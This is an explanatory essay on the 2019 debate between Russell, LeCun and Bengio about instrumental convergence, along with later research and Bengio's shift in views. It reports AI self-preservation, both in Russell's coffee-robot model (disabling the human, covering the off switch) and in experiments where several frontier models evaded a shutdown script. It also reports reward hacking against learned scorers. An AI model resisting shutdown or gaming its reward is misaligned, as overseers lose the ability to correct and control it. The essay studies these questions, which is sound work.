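# Yoshua Bengio's middle position in the 2019 debate between Stuart Russell and Yann LeCun on instrumental convergence

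## What were Russell and LeCun arguing about?

Instrumental convergence is the claim that AI systems with very different final goals would pursue the same intermediate ones, such as self-preservation and power. On 26 September 2019, Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, posted a link on Facebook to *Don’t Fear the Terminator*, a short Scientific American opinion piece he had written with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. Several prominent AI researchers argued about instrumental convergence in the comments. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, objected. Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award with LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton for work on deep learning, pressed LeCun to answer Russell and later summarised both sides. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, and a few others joined in. Ben Pace then copied the thread,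 with light edits to formatting and typos, to LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* (2019).

LeCun and Zador used biology to argue that intelligence does not entail a drive to dominate. They described intelligence as the ability to acquire and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal, and said it does not supply the goal. They thought people confuse intelligence with dominance because the two went together in the history of violent primates like us. Orangutans are also intelligent but live largely solitary lives, and female Asian elephants cooperate closely without clear hierarchies. LeCun and Zador argued that animals have a survival instinct because of natural selection, which AI systems never went through. They concluded that AI systems have no such instinct and that their intelligence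 can serve whatever goals people set. LeCun and Zador worried more about AI weapons, lost jobs and inequality.

This is a good answer to anyone who thinks that a sufficiently intelligent system will automatically want to rule, but it removes only one possible source of a survival drive. Russell had a different source in mind: a system may pursue survival as an *instrumental goal*, which is something it pursues because it helps to reach another goal. An AI system's *objective* is the quantity that its makers build or train it to maximise, usually called reward in reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error. *Value misalignment* is a gap between what people want and what the objective rewards. Elliot Olds, the first commenter in the thread, gave the argument in its usual form: a capable AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market will resist shutdown,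 because it can't make money when it is off.

### The coffee robot

Russell made the same point with a Markov decision process (MDP), a simple mathematical model of choice over time. An MDP specifies the states a world can be in, the actions open to an agent in each state, the probability that each action leads to each next state, and the reward the agent collects. What happens next depends only on the present state and action. A policy is a rule that picks an action in every state, and an optimal policy collects the most reward on average.

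In Russell's MDP, the only reward comes from fetching coffee. A human has some probability, however small, of switching the robot off, and the robot has a button that switches off the human. Russell gave no numbers, so the ones here are illustrative. The coffee is worth 1, everything else is worth 0, and the human has a 0.01 probability of switching the robot off before it gets back. If the robot leaves the human alone, its expected reward is 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99. If it disables the human first, it is certain to get the coffee, so its expected reward is 1. The optimal policy is therefore to disable the human, even though this raises the expected reward by only 0.01. Russell wanted to show only that a robot could do this without hatred, ambition or a wish to live, none of which is in the model.

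If the robot's objective also includes what LeCun called a safeguard term, which penalises harmful behaviour, disabling the human yields 1 − *c*, where *c* is the penalty. The robot refrains when this is less than 0.99, so when *c* exceeds 0.01. LeCun was therefore right that a very small term can be enough. But the threshold equals the probability that the human reaches for the switch multiplied by the value of the coffee. If the human grows alarmed and that probability rises to 0.5, a penalty of 0.02, which was enough before, no longer stops the robot.

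A designer could make *c* enormous, but the robot could still protect itself through actions that the penalty does not cover. Suppose it can put an unbreakable cover over its off switch, which hurts nobody. The coffee is again certain and no penalty applies, so this option yields 1, against 0.99 for leaving things alone and 1 − *c* for disabling the human. The robot covers the switch, however large *c* is. Zador gave nearly the same example, writing that an omnipotent robot would have endless ways to survive without killing anyone, such as a forcefield around the off switch. Russell replied that he was also trying to avoid a robot that nobody can switch off.

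The designer can penalise covers as well, but then has to anticipate the robot's next workaround. Richard Mallah, another commenter, thought there were too many such caveats to write into an objective one by one, and strong commercial reasons to launch a product before the list was long enough. Later theory suggests that a longer list may not be enough. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward, summed over time, can secure all five standard conditions of corrigibility (roughly, an agent's readiness to accept correction and shutdown) across a certain class of decision problems. It proposes keeping the safety rewards separate and ranking them strictly above the task reward, so that no amount of reward for fetching coffee can outweigh them.

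### LeCun's safeguards and Zador's objection

When Bengio asked LeCun for his response, LeCun gave five reasons not to worry:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself, and its owner can turn it off.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine an open-ended objective without safeguard terms.
3. Competent designers would include a way to add new terms when unforeseen bad behaviour turns up, much as education and laws do for people.
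4. Any machine is a physical thing and open to physical attack. A virus is far less intelligent than a person and can still kill one.
5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win every time given similar computing resources, because specialised machines beat general ones.

Turning the robot off after the coffee arrives works in the toy model, but the danger arises while the robot is still on its way, and an objective like "make as much money as possible" is never completed. LeCun treated physical attack and the specialised guard machine as backstops for when the objective has already gone wrong. His main claim was that simple terms in the objective would prevent the behaviour in the first place. He said Russell's scenario belonged to a fantasy world where engineers brilliant enough to build a superintelligence would foolishly leave out the safeguards. He remarked that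 cars without brakes would kill people too, but nobody builds them that way.

Zador objected to the word "optimal". He argued that killing humans is risky because other humans will retaliate, and might also build protector robots at least as well armed as the coffee robots. He thought attacking people might be *a* solution to the robot's problem, as X = 642 and Y = −638 is a solution to X + Y = 4, but hardly the natural one. Russell answered that he had only said what was optimal in the MDP as he defined it, and that he found the proposed arms race terrifying.

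Both had a point. In the coffee model, retaliation has the same effect as the penalty *c*. If disabling the human brings a risk greater than 0.01 that other people will stop the robot, the robot does better to leave the human alone. But the threat works only while people are strong enough to carry it out, and it doesn't deter the robot from less conspicuous actions that provoke nobody.

### Facebook and the oil companies

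Rossi asked why anyone would build machines that are not aligned with human values. Russell replied that people do it all the time. Engineers follow what he called the standard model of AI, which assumes a fixed, known objective, such as clicks on social media or the total number of errors in labelling photos.

LeCun answered that Facebook, his employer, had stopped maximising clickthroughs several years earlier and had dropped time spent in the app as a criterion about two years earlier. Russell replied that Facebook had stopped because the objective was wrong, and that it had put this objective into a system that reached billions of people for hours every day. LeCun saw nothing remarkable in a company taking measures against bad side effects once they emerged.

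The episode is fair evidence for Russell's view that sensible people can deploy a bad objective at scale. It is equally fair evidence for LeCun's view that people can replace such an objective afterward, though the replacement succeeded in this case because the platform had no means of opposing it.

Russell cited fossil-fuel companies as a case where correction had failed. LeCun had written that existential threats have to be explicitly designed as such, and Russell pointed out that nobody designed climate change. He said that people had created corporations to maximise profit, and that the oil companies had anticipated global warming five decades earlier, planned for it, and outmanoeuvred everyone else despite losing the academic argument. The example is a strong answer to LeCun's remark about explicit design. It is weaker as evidence about AI, because the optimiser consists of people and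 LeCun regarded the control of corporations as a matter for law and economics that has nothing to do with AI as such.

By the end of the debate, LeCun listed the points on which he thought he and Russell agreed. Nobody can predict all the consequences of a fixed set of incentives, so objectives must be updatable, people must update them whenever bad effects appear, and there should be an easy way to train the details through simple interaction, as with children. He suggested that they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally producing a system that is both powerful enough to threaten humanity and somehow impossible to modify. He expected machines to be easier to govern than people because engineers can edit a machine's objective directly.

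LeCun also thought the discussion premature. He wrote that essentially no AI system of 2019 was autonomous. Engineers trained systems in advance, and the systems then carried out their task without regard to the objective and could not depart from what they had learned. Machines that invent new strategies existed in games and simple simulations, but nobody had a good design for one that worked in the real world. Until someone did, he said, they were "arguing about the sex of angels." Russell thought his argument applied to any system that optimises a fixed, known objective, so he did not need a specific design. He also argued that the problem got worse as systems got better at optimising. He wanted researchers to give up this standard model and build machines that are uncertain about the objective and leave alone anything whose value they cannot judge.

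### How probable is power-seeking?

Alex Turner, who was working on a mathematical theory of instrumental convergence when the thread appeared, later wrote a rather impatient review of it. He often agreed with Russell and Bengio and thought LeCun and Zador made some good points, but he found the whole debate confused. Russell had described one model in which the robot attacks, and Zador had given reasons to consider such models unnatural. Turner thought they should have chosen a task environment to represent the real world, stated their beliefs about which objective the agent might have, and then debated how likely it is that seeking power is optimal, or that an agent learns to seek it.

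*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) takes up the question about optimality. It cites both the LeCun and Zador article and the thread for the view that the worry comes from reading human traits into machines. It defines power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. Suppose an agent can settle permanently in any one of three states, one of which is "off", and that the states are worth 3, 2 and 1 in some order. "Off" is the best state in two of the six possible orders, so an optimal agent avoids shutdown in the other four. Turner and colleagues prove general versions of this result for Markov decision processes (MDPs) with the right symmetries. However the rewards are assigned, at least half of the ways of shuffling them among the states favour keeping options open. Turner and colleagues note that the theorems concern optimal policies in finite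 MDPs and that real designers do not pick objectives by shuffling.

Two later papers loosened the first limit. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, showed the same tendency in many decision procedures that are not optimal. Krakovna and Kramar (2023), in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, considered every goal that fits the rewards an agent received in training. If the agent's actual goal is a random draw from that set, and the agent meets a shutdown option in a wholly new situation, it avoids shutdown with probability at least *n*/(*n* + 1), where *n* is the number of states it can keep returning to for enough reward to matter. With nine such states, the probability is at least 90%.

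These results depend mostly on the random draw, and critics focused on it. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) replaces the "off" state with a large network of harmless states called Dreamland, where an agent can only count sheep. The same theorem then implies that most reward functions lead the agent to go to Dreamland and stay there. If that prediction seems implausible for a real system, the prediction about shutdown is also doubtful, because it relies on the same counting. Thorstad also separates two claims that the philosopher Nick Bostrom combined in his 2012 definition of instrumental convergence: that certain things would be useful for a wide range of goals, and that agents are therefore likely to pursue them. For example, few people rob banks, even though money would help most people with most of their plans.

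Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* assumes for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random, and finds only three biases: towards leaving less to chance, towards preserving one's present desires, and towards having more choices later. It finds no bias towards survival or resources as such. An agent that wants only to bring a quart of milk as soon as possible has no reason to hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk. This mostly supports LeCun. The exception is the bias towards preserving desires, because LeCun's remedy was to change a machine's objective once it misbehaved.

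*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches an intermediate conclusion. Tarsney proves that power is a convergent instrumental goal in a certain sense, but the result predicts little because it is often impossible to tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more for an agent with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, which is also the case that worried Russell. Even *The Veto Variable* (2026), which defends the claim that human override hinders an agent whatever its goal, concedes that this gives "an incentive, not a prediction". Turner came to agree with a critic that reasoning about optimal policies had been misguided, though he still thinks the theorems show something interesting.

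By then, researchers could also test actual systems. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, reviews an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen leading models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An instruction to comply is about as close as a prompt comes to one of LeCun's safeguard terms. Adding one cut the rate to 2% in o3 and zero in GPT-5, but left it at 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% only when the experimenters told it that shutdown took priority over every other instruction. Researchers at Google DeepMind later removed the resistance entirely in three leading models by explaining how to comply. Thorstad considers these results weak evidence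 for catastrophe, partly because nothing in the task could significantly harm anyone.

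## Where did Bengio stand between them?

Bengio began as a moderator. He wrote eight comments in *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, and LeCun answered the first, a one-sentence request, with five safeguards. The tone then worsened. LeCun complained that Russell had called him stupid in Vanity Fair, and Russell remarked that the National Rifle Association would approve of Zador's protector robots. Bengio then wrote that they were making progress towards a healthy debate and set out both sides as he understood them.

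Bengio mostly restated the arguments over dominance, instrumental goals and safeguards, but he also made Russell's arguments clearer. He understood Russell to be worried that value alignment was unsolved, that some gap would always remain between human values and an AI's objective, and that a powerful enough AI could exploit that gap, much as powerful corporations act legally but immorally. Russell had not argued explicitly against robots that fight rogue AIs, but Bengio inferred from the joke about the NRA an argument that such robots would carry weapons and could be misaligned too.

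Zador agreed with much of this, including that value alignment was important and unsolved, but thought that talk of killer robots distracted from more serious issues. LeCun objected that the defensive systems would be like police, not soldiers, with jurisdiction only over AIs. That describes the job people would give these systems but doesn't address the worry that the systems' own objective might be wrong.

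### The verdict and the 99.9% remark

Bengio thought the dispute came down to whether people can handle value misalignment. He feared that "it's not clear we can for sure", but added that "it also seems reasonable to think we will be able to in the future". With the first remark, he rejected LeCun's confidence that simple terms in the objective would be enough. The second was less of a concession to LeCun than it looks, because Russell also proposed a solution. The only approach Russell considered hopeless was working out the right objective in advance and putting it into the machine.

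Bengio then guessed that the two sides still disagreed because LeCun and Zador were satisfied with a 99.9% probability of fixing the alignment problem, while Russell was unwilling to take such an existential risk. The figure was Bengio's conjecture. Neither LeCun nor Zador gave a probability in the thread or discussed his.

Suppose that failure, the remaining 0.1%, means extinction. About 7.7 billion people were alive in 2019, so the expected number of deaths is 0.001 × 7.7 billion, or 7.7 million, not counting future generations. But there is also a 99.9% chance that everyone survives, so one person can reasonably call the gamble a near-certain success while another finds it intolerable.

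Still, the conjecture is probably too generous to both sides, because it implies that they agreed on the odds and differed only in how much risk they would accept. LeCun explicitly denied a high risk of building an existential threat by accident. If he put the risk at one in a billion, the expected number of deaths would be about eight, and he could be as cautious as Russell and still not worry. Russell thought the standard way of building AI would get worse as machines improved, so he is unlikely to have given it a 99.9% chance of being safe.

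### One careless person

Bengio next raised a worry that he thought the others had mostly passed over. Even if there are ways to prevent rogue AIs, he asked, how can anyone guarantee "that no single human will act stupidly" and unleash a dangerous one? He thought greed for power was a more likely motive than stupidity, and he didn't think the AI had to be superintelligent for this to be very concerning. Parlons Futur's *The fascinating Facebook debate between Yann LeCun, Stuart Russel and Yoshua Bengio*, another transcript of the exchange, prints this worry, the verdict and the summary as a single comment.

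This is a problem for LeCun's case, which relied on designers not being "unbelievably stupid", because all of them would have to be sensible, not just most. If, for illustration, 100 groups could build a dangerous system and each independently had a 99% chance of including proper safeguards, the chance that all of them would do so is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37%. It is therefore more likely than not that at least one would fail. LeCun's comparison with car brakes obscures this problem, because a single car without brakes can do only limited damage.

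Bengio also applied the idea of value misalignment to people and companies. His examples were the tragedy of the commons, corruption, and companies that lie to sell cigarettes or oil. In each case the interests of someone with power diverge from the common good, and he expected AI to make this worse by giving more power to one person or organisation. LeCun replied that humanity had been correcting misaligned values for millennia, by teaching children and by making laws for adults, corporations and governments. He admitted that the control of corporations and governments occasionally fails, and called this a much more immediate existential threat than AI.

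### What he granted LeCun

Bengio said LeCun made "good points" in arguing that engineers can edit a machine's objective directly. He agreed that people have much more control over machines than over other people, because they can design and train a machine's objective. He also hoped that values learned from experience would hold up better in unforeseen situations than hard rules like those in much of the legal system. A learned objective might extend to a case that the rule writers didn't think of but that resembles earlier ones, such as the robot that harms nobody but covers its own off switch.

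He wanted to treat companies the same way and penalise them, for example through taxes, when they hurt the common good without breaking an explicit law. He also concluded that no person, company or AI should have too much power.

But Bengio found it hard to rule out completely that AI systems might one day surpass human intellectual power in ways that could foil people's attempts to set harmless objectives, though he thought this unlikely in the near future. So he wanted more research on value alignment and on how machines can learn moral values, and perhaps also public policies to make people less likely to build an AI without proper failsafes.

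### Can another AI set the objective?

LeCun replied that if people can build AIs that clever, they can also build equally powerful AIs to set the objectives, "sort of like the discriminator in GANs".

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two neural networks. The generator turns random noise into samples, such as pictures. The discriminator receives real and generated pictures and estimates the probability that each is real. Training makes the discriminator better at telling them apart and the generator better at fooling it. Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues (2014) introduced the method in *Generative Adversarial Nets*, where they compared the generator to counterfeiters and the discriminator to police. Bengio was a co-author, so he knew LeCun's example well. In LeCun's proposal, the AI that acts takes the generator's place and a second AI judges its behaviour, so nobody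 has to write down what good behaviour is.

Bengio replied that discriminators tend to be biased, meaning their errors lean in a particular direction. He said the same of critics in actor–critic reinforcement learning, where an actor chooses actions and a critic estimates how much reward will follow. For this reason, he said, practitioners use the critic as a baseline to reduce the variance, or random noise, in learning, rather than as the objective.

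Suppose two moves earn 7 and 4 points. If the critic's baseline is 5, the moves come out at +2 and −1, and training favours the first. If the baseline is badly wrong, say 10, they come out at −3 and −6. The first move is still 3 points ahead, so over many trials training shifts towards it. A bad baseline makes learning slower and noisier, but the real rewards still determine which move training favours.

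Bengio's description fits only some actor-critic methods. Pfau and Vinyals (2016) explain in *Connecting Generative Adversarial Networks and Actor-Critic Methods* that in others, the actor trains directly on the critic's estimates and can run into trouble much like that of GANs. Bengio had worked on such a method himself, with Bahdanau, Brakel and other colleagues. In *An Actor-Critic Algorithm for Sequence Prediction* (2016), they trained a translation system on a critic's estimates of how good the finished translation would be after each possible next word, accepting "significant bias" in return for less variance. The critic could severely overestimate words that the actor rarely tried, and training converged only after they added a penalty that pulled the critic's estimates towards their average. *Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (2018) proves that training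 an actor against an approximate critic pushes the value estimates too high, and finds clear overestimation in simulated control tasks. These methods are closer to LeCun's proposal than the ones Bengio described, because the critic is the objective, and they support Bengio's point about bias.

He also said that training a generator against a *fixed* discriminator does not work, because it converges to a single mode, or type of output. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) explain in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that if the discriminator never changes, the generator does best by producing only the output with the highest score. In ordinary GAN training, the discriminator keeps learning and lowers that output's score, but this doesn't always solve the problem. When Metz and colleagues trained a standard GAN on eight clusters of points arranged in a circle, the generator moved from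 cluster to cluster and never covered them all at once.

Collapse is worse when the top-scoring output is a mistake. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example. A system can produce A, B or C, whose true values are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The scorer gives them 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, so it correctly ranks A above B but puts C, the worst option, narrowly first. Before training, the system produces A and B 49% of the time each and C only 2% of the time, so the error hardly matters and the average true value is 0.74. If training maximises only the score, the system produces C every time and the average falls to 0.40.

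Bengio allowed for one exception: the generator need not collapse if training also rewards entropy, a measure of how widely the outputs spread. Developers of language models often use a close relative, a penalty for moving away from the model's original probabilities. With a penalty of strength λ, the new probability of each option is proportional to its old probability multiplied by *e* to the power of (score/λ). Applied to the same three options, this gives:

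| Penalty strength λ | A | B | C | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49% | 49% | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.1 | 77% | 19% | 4% | 0.82 |
| 0.005 | 31% | almost 0% | 69% | 0.55 |
| No penalty | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.40 |

Gentle training against a flawed scorer is an improvement, because the scorer is right about A and B. Harder training finds the flaw.

Later work mostly supports Bengio's caveat about entropy. Korbak and Perez (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, show that maximising reward alone collapses a language model's output, and that adding a KL penalty turns training into a Bayesian update of the original model. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) shows that the penalty amounts to an entropy bonus plus a term favouring whatever the original model found likely. It also proves that every option the original model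 could produce keeps some probability, but that probability can be negligible in practice. At λ = 0.005, option B keeps a probability of less than one in a trillion. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) describes collapse as still pervasive, and notes that an entropy bonus can fail once a system is confident in a poor solution. A wider spread of outputs also doesn't correct the scorer.

Developers now do something close to what LeCun suggested. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a reward model on people's judgements of a language model's answers, then train the language model to score highly on it. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that high scores reflect real quality early in training, but come to depend mostly on superficial features as training pushes the language model towards unfamiliar kinds of answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore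 recommends checking the finished system against fresh human judgements, among other tests. One network can usefully supply another's objective, as LeCun said, but the problem Bengio described appears when training relies on that objective too heavily.

LeCun could still answer that the scorer doesn't have to stay fixed, and he did want objectives that people can update. But correcting the error about C requires new information about C's true value. In a GAN, that information comes from real pictures. For a scorer of moral behaviour, it would have to come from human judgements, not from making the scorer more powerful. Those judgements would have to stay reliable even when the AI is cleverer than the people making them, which was the case Bengio had raised.

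Bengio concluded that there was much more research to do, with "lots of unknown unknowns" about how AIs could learn moral objectives. He was not afraid of research challenges, but he could understand why some people worried about increasingly powerful AIs with misaligned objectives.

### Why he liked Russell's approach

In the same comment, Bengio told LeCun that he liked Russell's approach because it considered uncertainty as well as the objective. Bengio said an AI should estimate how uncertain the consequences of its actions are and avoid actions that might hurt people. It should stay on a conservative course where it is highly confident of completing its task without collateral damage. Bengio's version differs slightly from Russell's, in which the AI is mainly uncertain about what people value.

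The three options show why this might help. Suppose the scorer also reports a margin of error, say 0.05 for A and B, and 0.30 for C because it has rarely seen C. A cautious system compares the lowest plausible scores, which are 0.57 for A, 0.43 for B and 0.34 for C, and chooses A. The scorer is still wrong about C, but that error no longer determines the choice. This depends on a good estimate of the uncertainty. If the scorer is overconfident and gives C a margin of 0.05 too, C's lowest score is 0.59 and the system chooses C again.

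Bengio then returned to common ground with LeCun. He thought they were both trying to say that what they were discussing was quite different from the Terminator scenarios that some in the media were brandishing. He also agreed that the strengths and weaknesses of future AIs were largely unknown. LeCun considered the discussion premature, but Bengio thought it was "not too early to start thinking about these issues".

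Another commenter, Yuri Barzov, asked whether people knew enough about themselves to build a fault-proof, friendly superintelligence. Bengio said no, but added that nobody knew it to be infeasible either. He said such machines were "not for tomorrow" and that researchers had intellectual tools that might or might not lead to solutions.

### Growing power

Bengio's last comment, which ended the thread, answered LeCun's list of points of agreement. Bengio accepted that people must update objectives as bad effects emerge, but worried that some agents were gradually gaining power. At the time, these were mostly large companies and some governments, but they might later include AI systems.

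Bengio wrote that when agents were only weak humans, a bad law or a misaligned objective did limited, local damage. Smarter agents can exploit the misalignment more easily and threaten the whole of society, leaving little time or warning to react. This is probably his best argument against LeCun, because it accepts LeCun's method of correcting mistakes as they appear but challenges the assumption that people will notice a mistake while they can still fix it. Facebook had time to replace its objective, but Bengio argued that more powerful agents would leave less time. LeCun did not reply in the thread.

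### Was it a middle position?

Bengio stood between Russell and LeCun more in his tone and level of alarm than in his views. He agreed with Russell that an AI could become dangerous without anyone designing it to be, and that work on the problem should start right away. He agreed with LeCun that such machines were far off, and shared much of LeCun's hope that people could train good values into them. These views are consistent, since a problem can be real, distant and probably solvable, but they mean that much of his calm depended on such machines being far off.

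Bengio's view on people misusing AI differed from both Russell's and LeCun's rather than falling between them. He treated the concentration of power as a danger whether or not anyone solved the technical problem. LeCun left the control of corporations to law and economics, and Russell mentioned corporations mainly as examples of what a fixed objective can do.

Readers at the time paid more attention to Bengio's manner than to his arguments. Pace's introduction to *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More* expressed "major respect" for everyone involved and singled out Bengio for "great facilitation". Two weeks after the thread began, The Next Web's *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019) reproduced Russell's coffee robot and all five of LeCun's safeguards but did not mention Bengio. Yet the article closed with the same question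 that Bengio's remark about 99.9% had addressed, which was how much time and money to spend on a theoretical problem that, by many expert estimates, had a "very-close-to-zero" chance of ever occurring.

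## Why did his doubts not alarm him until 2023?

Bengio already doubted in 2017 that people could fully align an AI. That January he attended a conference whose participants drew up the Asilomar AI Principles, one of which required assurance that highly autonomous systems would keep to human values. In Conn's *Yoshua Bengio Interview* (2017), he accepted this principle except for the word "assured", because it was "not totally clear we'll be able to perfectly align". He said that many human values are innate, so machines may not be able to learn them from data, and that philosophy or introspection may not uncover them either. He expressed nearly the same doubt in the thread more than two and a half years later, and it did not alarm him either time.

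### Misuse came first

In 2016, Bengio thought that, for the foreseeable future, military uses of AI, manipulative advertising and lost jobs were more worrying than computers taking over. When Knight (2016), in *Will Machines Eliminate Us?*, asked whether AI could start improving itself and become hard to control, Bengio answered that machines improved very slowly, in specialised ways, from millions of examples. He still thought people ought to discuss the eventual consequences of AI. One commenter in *Yoshua Bengio on AI progress, hype and risks*, a LessWrong discussion of the interview, pointed out that Bengio had given good reasons to think human extinction was not imminent, but had said almost nothing about extinction at a later date.

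His priorities were the same in 2019. In April, Common Dreams' *Pioneer in Field Warns Dangers Posed by Artificial Intelligence 'Very Real'* (2019) quoted his warning that those in power could use AI to keep and increase their power, and that self-regulation would not work. He called the threat to democracy the biggest risk in Takahashi's *Interview with Yoshua Bengio, Pioneer of AI* (2019) that June, and also mentioned killer drones, political advertising, concentrated power and unrest caused by automation.

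Takahashi also asked when human-level AI would arrive. "It could be ten years, it could be 100 years," Bengio said. He borrowed LeCun's comparison of researchers to climbers on a mountain who can't see how many higher peaks lie behind it. But about a month after the thread, he sounded surer. He said in *Why Terminator*, a BBC News article on that autumn's new Terminator film, that superintelligent AI was very far off and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. He added that the best systems of the day could not even control the body of a mouse.

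These statements don't strictly contradict each other, because superintelligence goes beyond human-level AI, and he had told Takahashi there was a long way to go. But someone who thinks human-level AI could be ten years away has reason to be less calm than Bengio appeared in the BBC article.

### A student and a book

By then Bengio had known the argument about shutdown for years. When David Krueger came to Montreal in 2013 for a master's degree, he already feared that AI could cause human extinction. He later told Canadian MPs that he had hoped the experts had good reasons not to be concerned, but found that nobody was really thinking about it.

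In The Real AI's *Diary of a Doomer*, Krueger recalls that when Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew publicity, Bengio, one of his supervisors, thought that people read too much science fiction. Bengio played down concerns about AI on Radio-Canada. He told his research group's mailing list about the appearance and shared an article criticising an open letter on AI from the Future of Life Institute. Krueger objected, and the discussion ran to 66 replies, 21 from Krueger and 11 from Bengio. Krueger's opening email quoted a research agenda on why a system that picks the best actions for a task would naturally avoid being switched off. Russell's coffee robot illustrates the same point.

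Krueger wrote the memoir long afterwards and plainly feels vindicated, but he reprints the email itself. Bengio gave a similar account in Obsolete's *Yoshua Bengio on Why AI Labs are “Playing Dice with Humanity’s Future”*, an interview from autumn 2023. He said that Krueger had been very concerned and that he himself "didn't really pay too much attention". Bengio may nevertheless have shifted a little. In the 2016 LessWrong discussion, a PhD student in his lab wrote that they had talked about the issue several times and that Bengio "has moved".

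Russell was the other influence Bengio named. Bengio had found Russell's talk at the 2017 conference "pretty inspiring", and later read a preprint of *Human Compatible*, Russell's 2019 book on keeping control of AI. CHAI's *Human Compatible Out In Stores* (2019), an announcement from Russell's research centre dated 8 October, includes Bengio's endorsement of the book as "essential reading". He had therefore read it no later than twelve days after the thread began. He may well have read it earlier, since publishers usually collect endorsements in advance. His praise for Russell's approach in the thread doesn't show that he had, because he could have learned of the approach from the talk.

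In his August 2023 essay *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio wrote that the book had made him more aware of a possible existential risk. He understood the argument about misalignment "intellectually" but had not absorbed what it meant for him and his career. At the time, he still believed that AI research was on a good course and needed only some adjustments, such as rules against discrimination and a ban on lethal autonomous weapons.

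### ChatGPT and GPT-4

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures. He found cases where it produced incoherent text, which suggested to him that it was still far from the slow, deliberate reasoning psychologists call *system 2*. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. He concluded that the best systems had largely mastered language and were mostly passing the Turing test, in which a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.

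In 2016 Bengio told Knight he would recognise that a machine understood language when people could give it a paragraph, ask any question about it, and get a reasonable answer. He thought this was still far off. In 2023 he told The New Yorker Radio Hour that he had expected something like ChatGPT's competence in perhaps 10 or 20 years. He had good reason to be surprised, because ChatGPT could do much of what he had earlier named as a hard problem.

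GPT-4, released in March 2023, showed clear progress in reasoning. Bengio thought it likely that its developers had changed nothing fundamental and had only used more computing power and trained it longer or on better data. That undercut arguments, including some in his own papers, that system 2 abilities required something existing models lacked. He had also spent more than two years on a new training method that he thought might supply those abilities. If larger models already had some of them and his own research might supply the rest, he could no longer assume that many more obstacles remained.

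Bengio, in *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, written in June 2023, reported that his horizon had fallen from between 20 and 100 years to between 5 and 20. But his accounts of both the old forecast and the new one vary:

| Statement | Earlier expectation | New expectation |
|---|---|---|
| Takahashi, June 2019 | 10 or 100 years, human-level AI | |
| The New Yorker Radio Hour, 2023 | Perhaps 50 years, human-level AI | As few as 5 years, smarter than humans |
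| Bengio's FAQ, June 2023 | 20 to 100 years, superhuman AI | 5 to 20 years, superhuman AI, 95% confidence |
| Bengio's essay, August 2023 | Decades to centuries, human-level AI | 5 to 20 years, human-level AI, 90% confidence |

Oddly, Bengio gave 95% confidence for superhuman AI, the harder milestone, and only 90% for human-level AI. The two may have been almost the same to him, because he accepted Hinton's argument that human-level AI would automatically become superhuman. Computers can copy what they learn to one another far faster than people can, since human speech carries only about 39 bits a second. Even so, 90% confidence implies twice the chance of being wrong that 95% does, and Bengio published no model behind either figure. It is safer to read both as a considered guess that human-level AI was now years or a couple of decades away.

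### The letters of 2023

On 29 March 2023, Bengio signed an open letter calling on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter* from Mila, the Montreal institute he founded. *FLI open letter*, a LessWrong post about the letter, also lists Russell as a signatory.

Bengio said in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he probably would not have signed such a letter a year earlier. But most of his reasons would have fitted his 2019 interviews. He stressed disinformation, concentrated power and the danger to democracy. He thought people with bad intentions, or people unaware of the consequences of their actions, were likely to cause harm. He considered it technically wrong to claim GPT-4 would become autonomous, but warned that someone might develop dangerous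 autonomous systems in the foreseeable future. On existential risk, he distanced himself from much of the writing on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, arguing that risks become more uncertain the further away they are.

In May, Bengio and Hinton were the lead signatories of a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Krueger, the student whose warnings Bengio had largely ignored, had initiated the statement, which made Bengio's new view famous.

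Bengio has said that his concern grew gradually over the winter and spring, and his reasons for signing the two letters are consistent with this. He also began reading more about AI safety and concluded, as he wrote in his August essay, that nobody yet knew how to keep an AI agent under control.

### One plus one equals two

Bengio gave Obsolete a compact explanation of the change. Russell's book had begun to show him that making AI safe was not easy. Then his timeline shortened, and "one plus one equals two". Written out, the argument is:

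1. Nobody knows how to make AI that is smarter than people safe.
2. Such AI may arrive within 5 to 20 years.
3. People may therefore build it before anyone knows how to make it safe.

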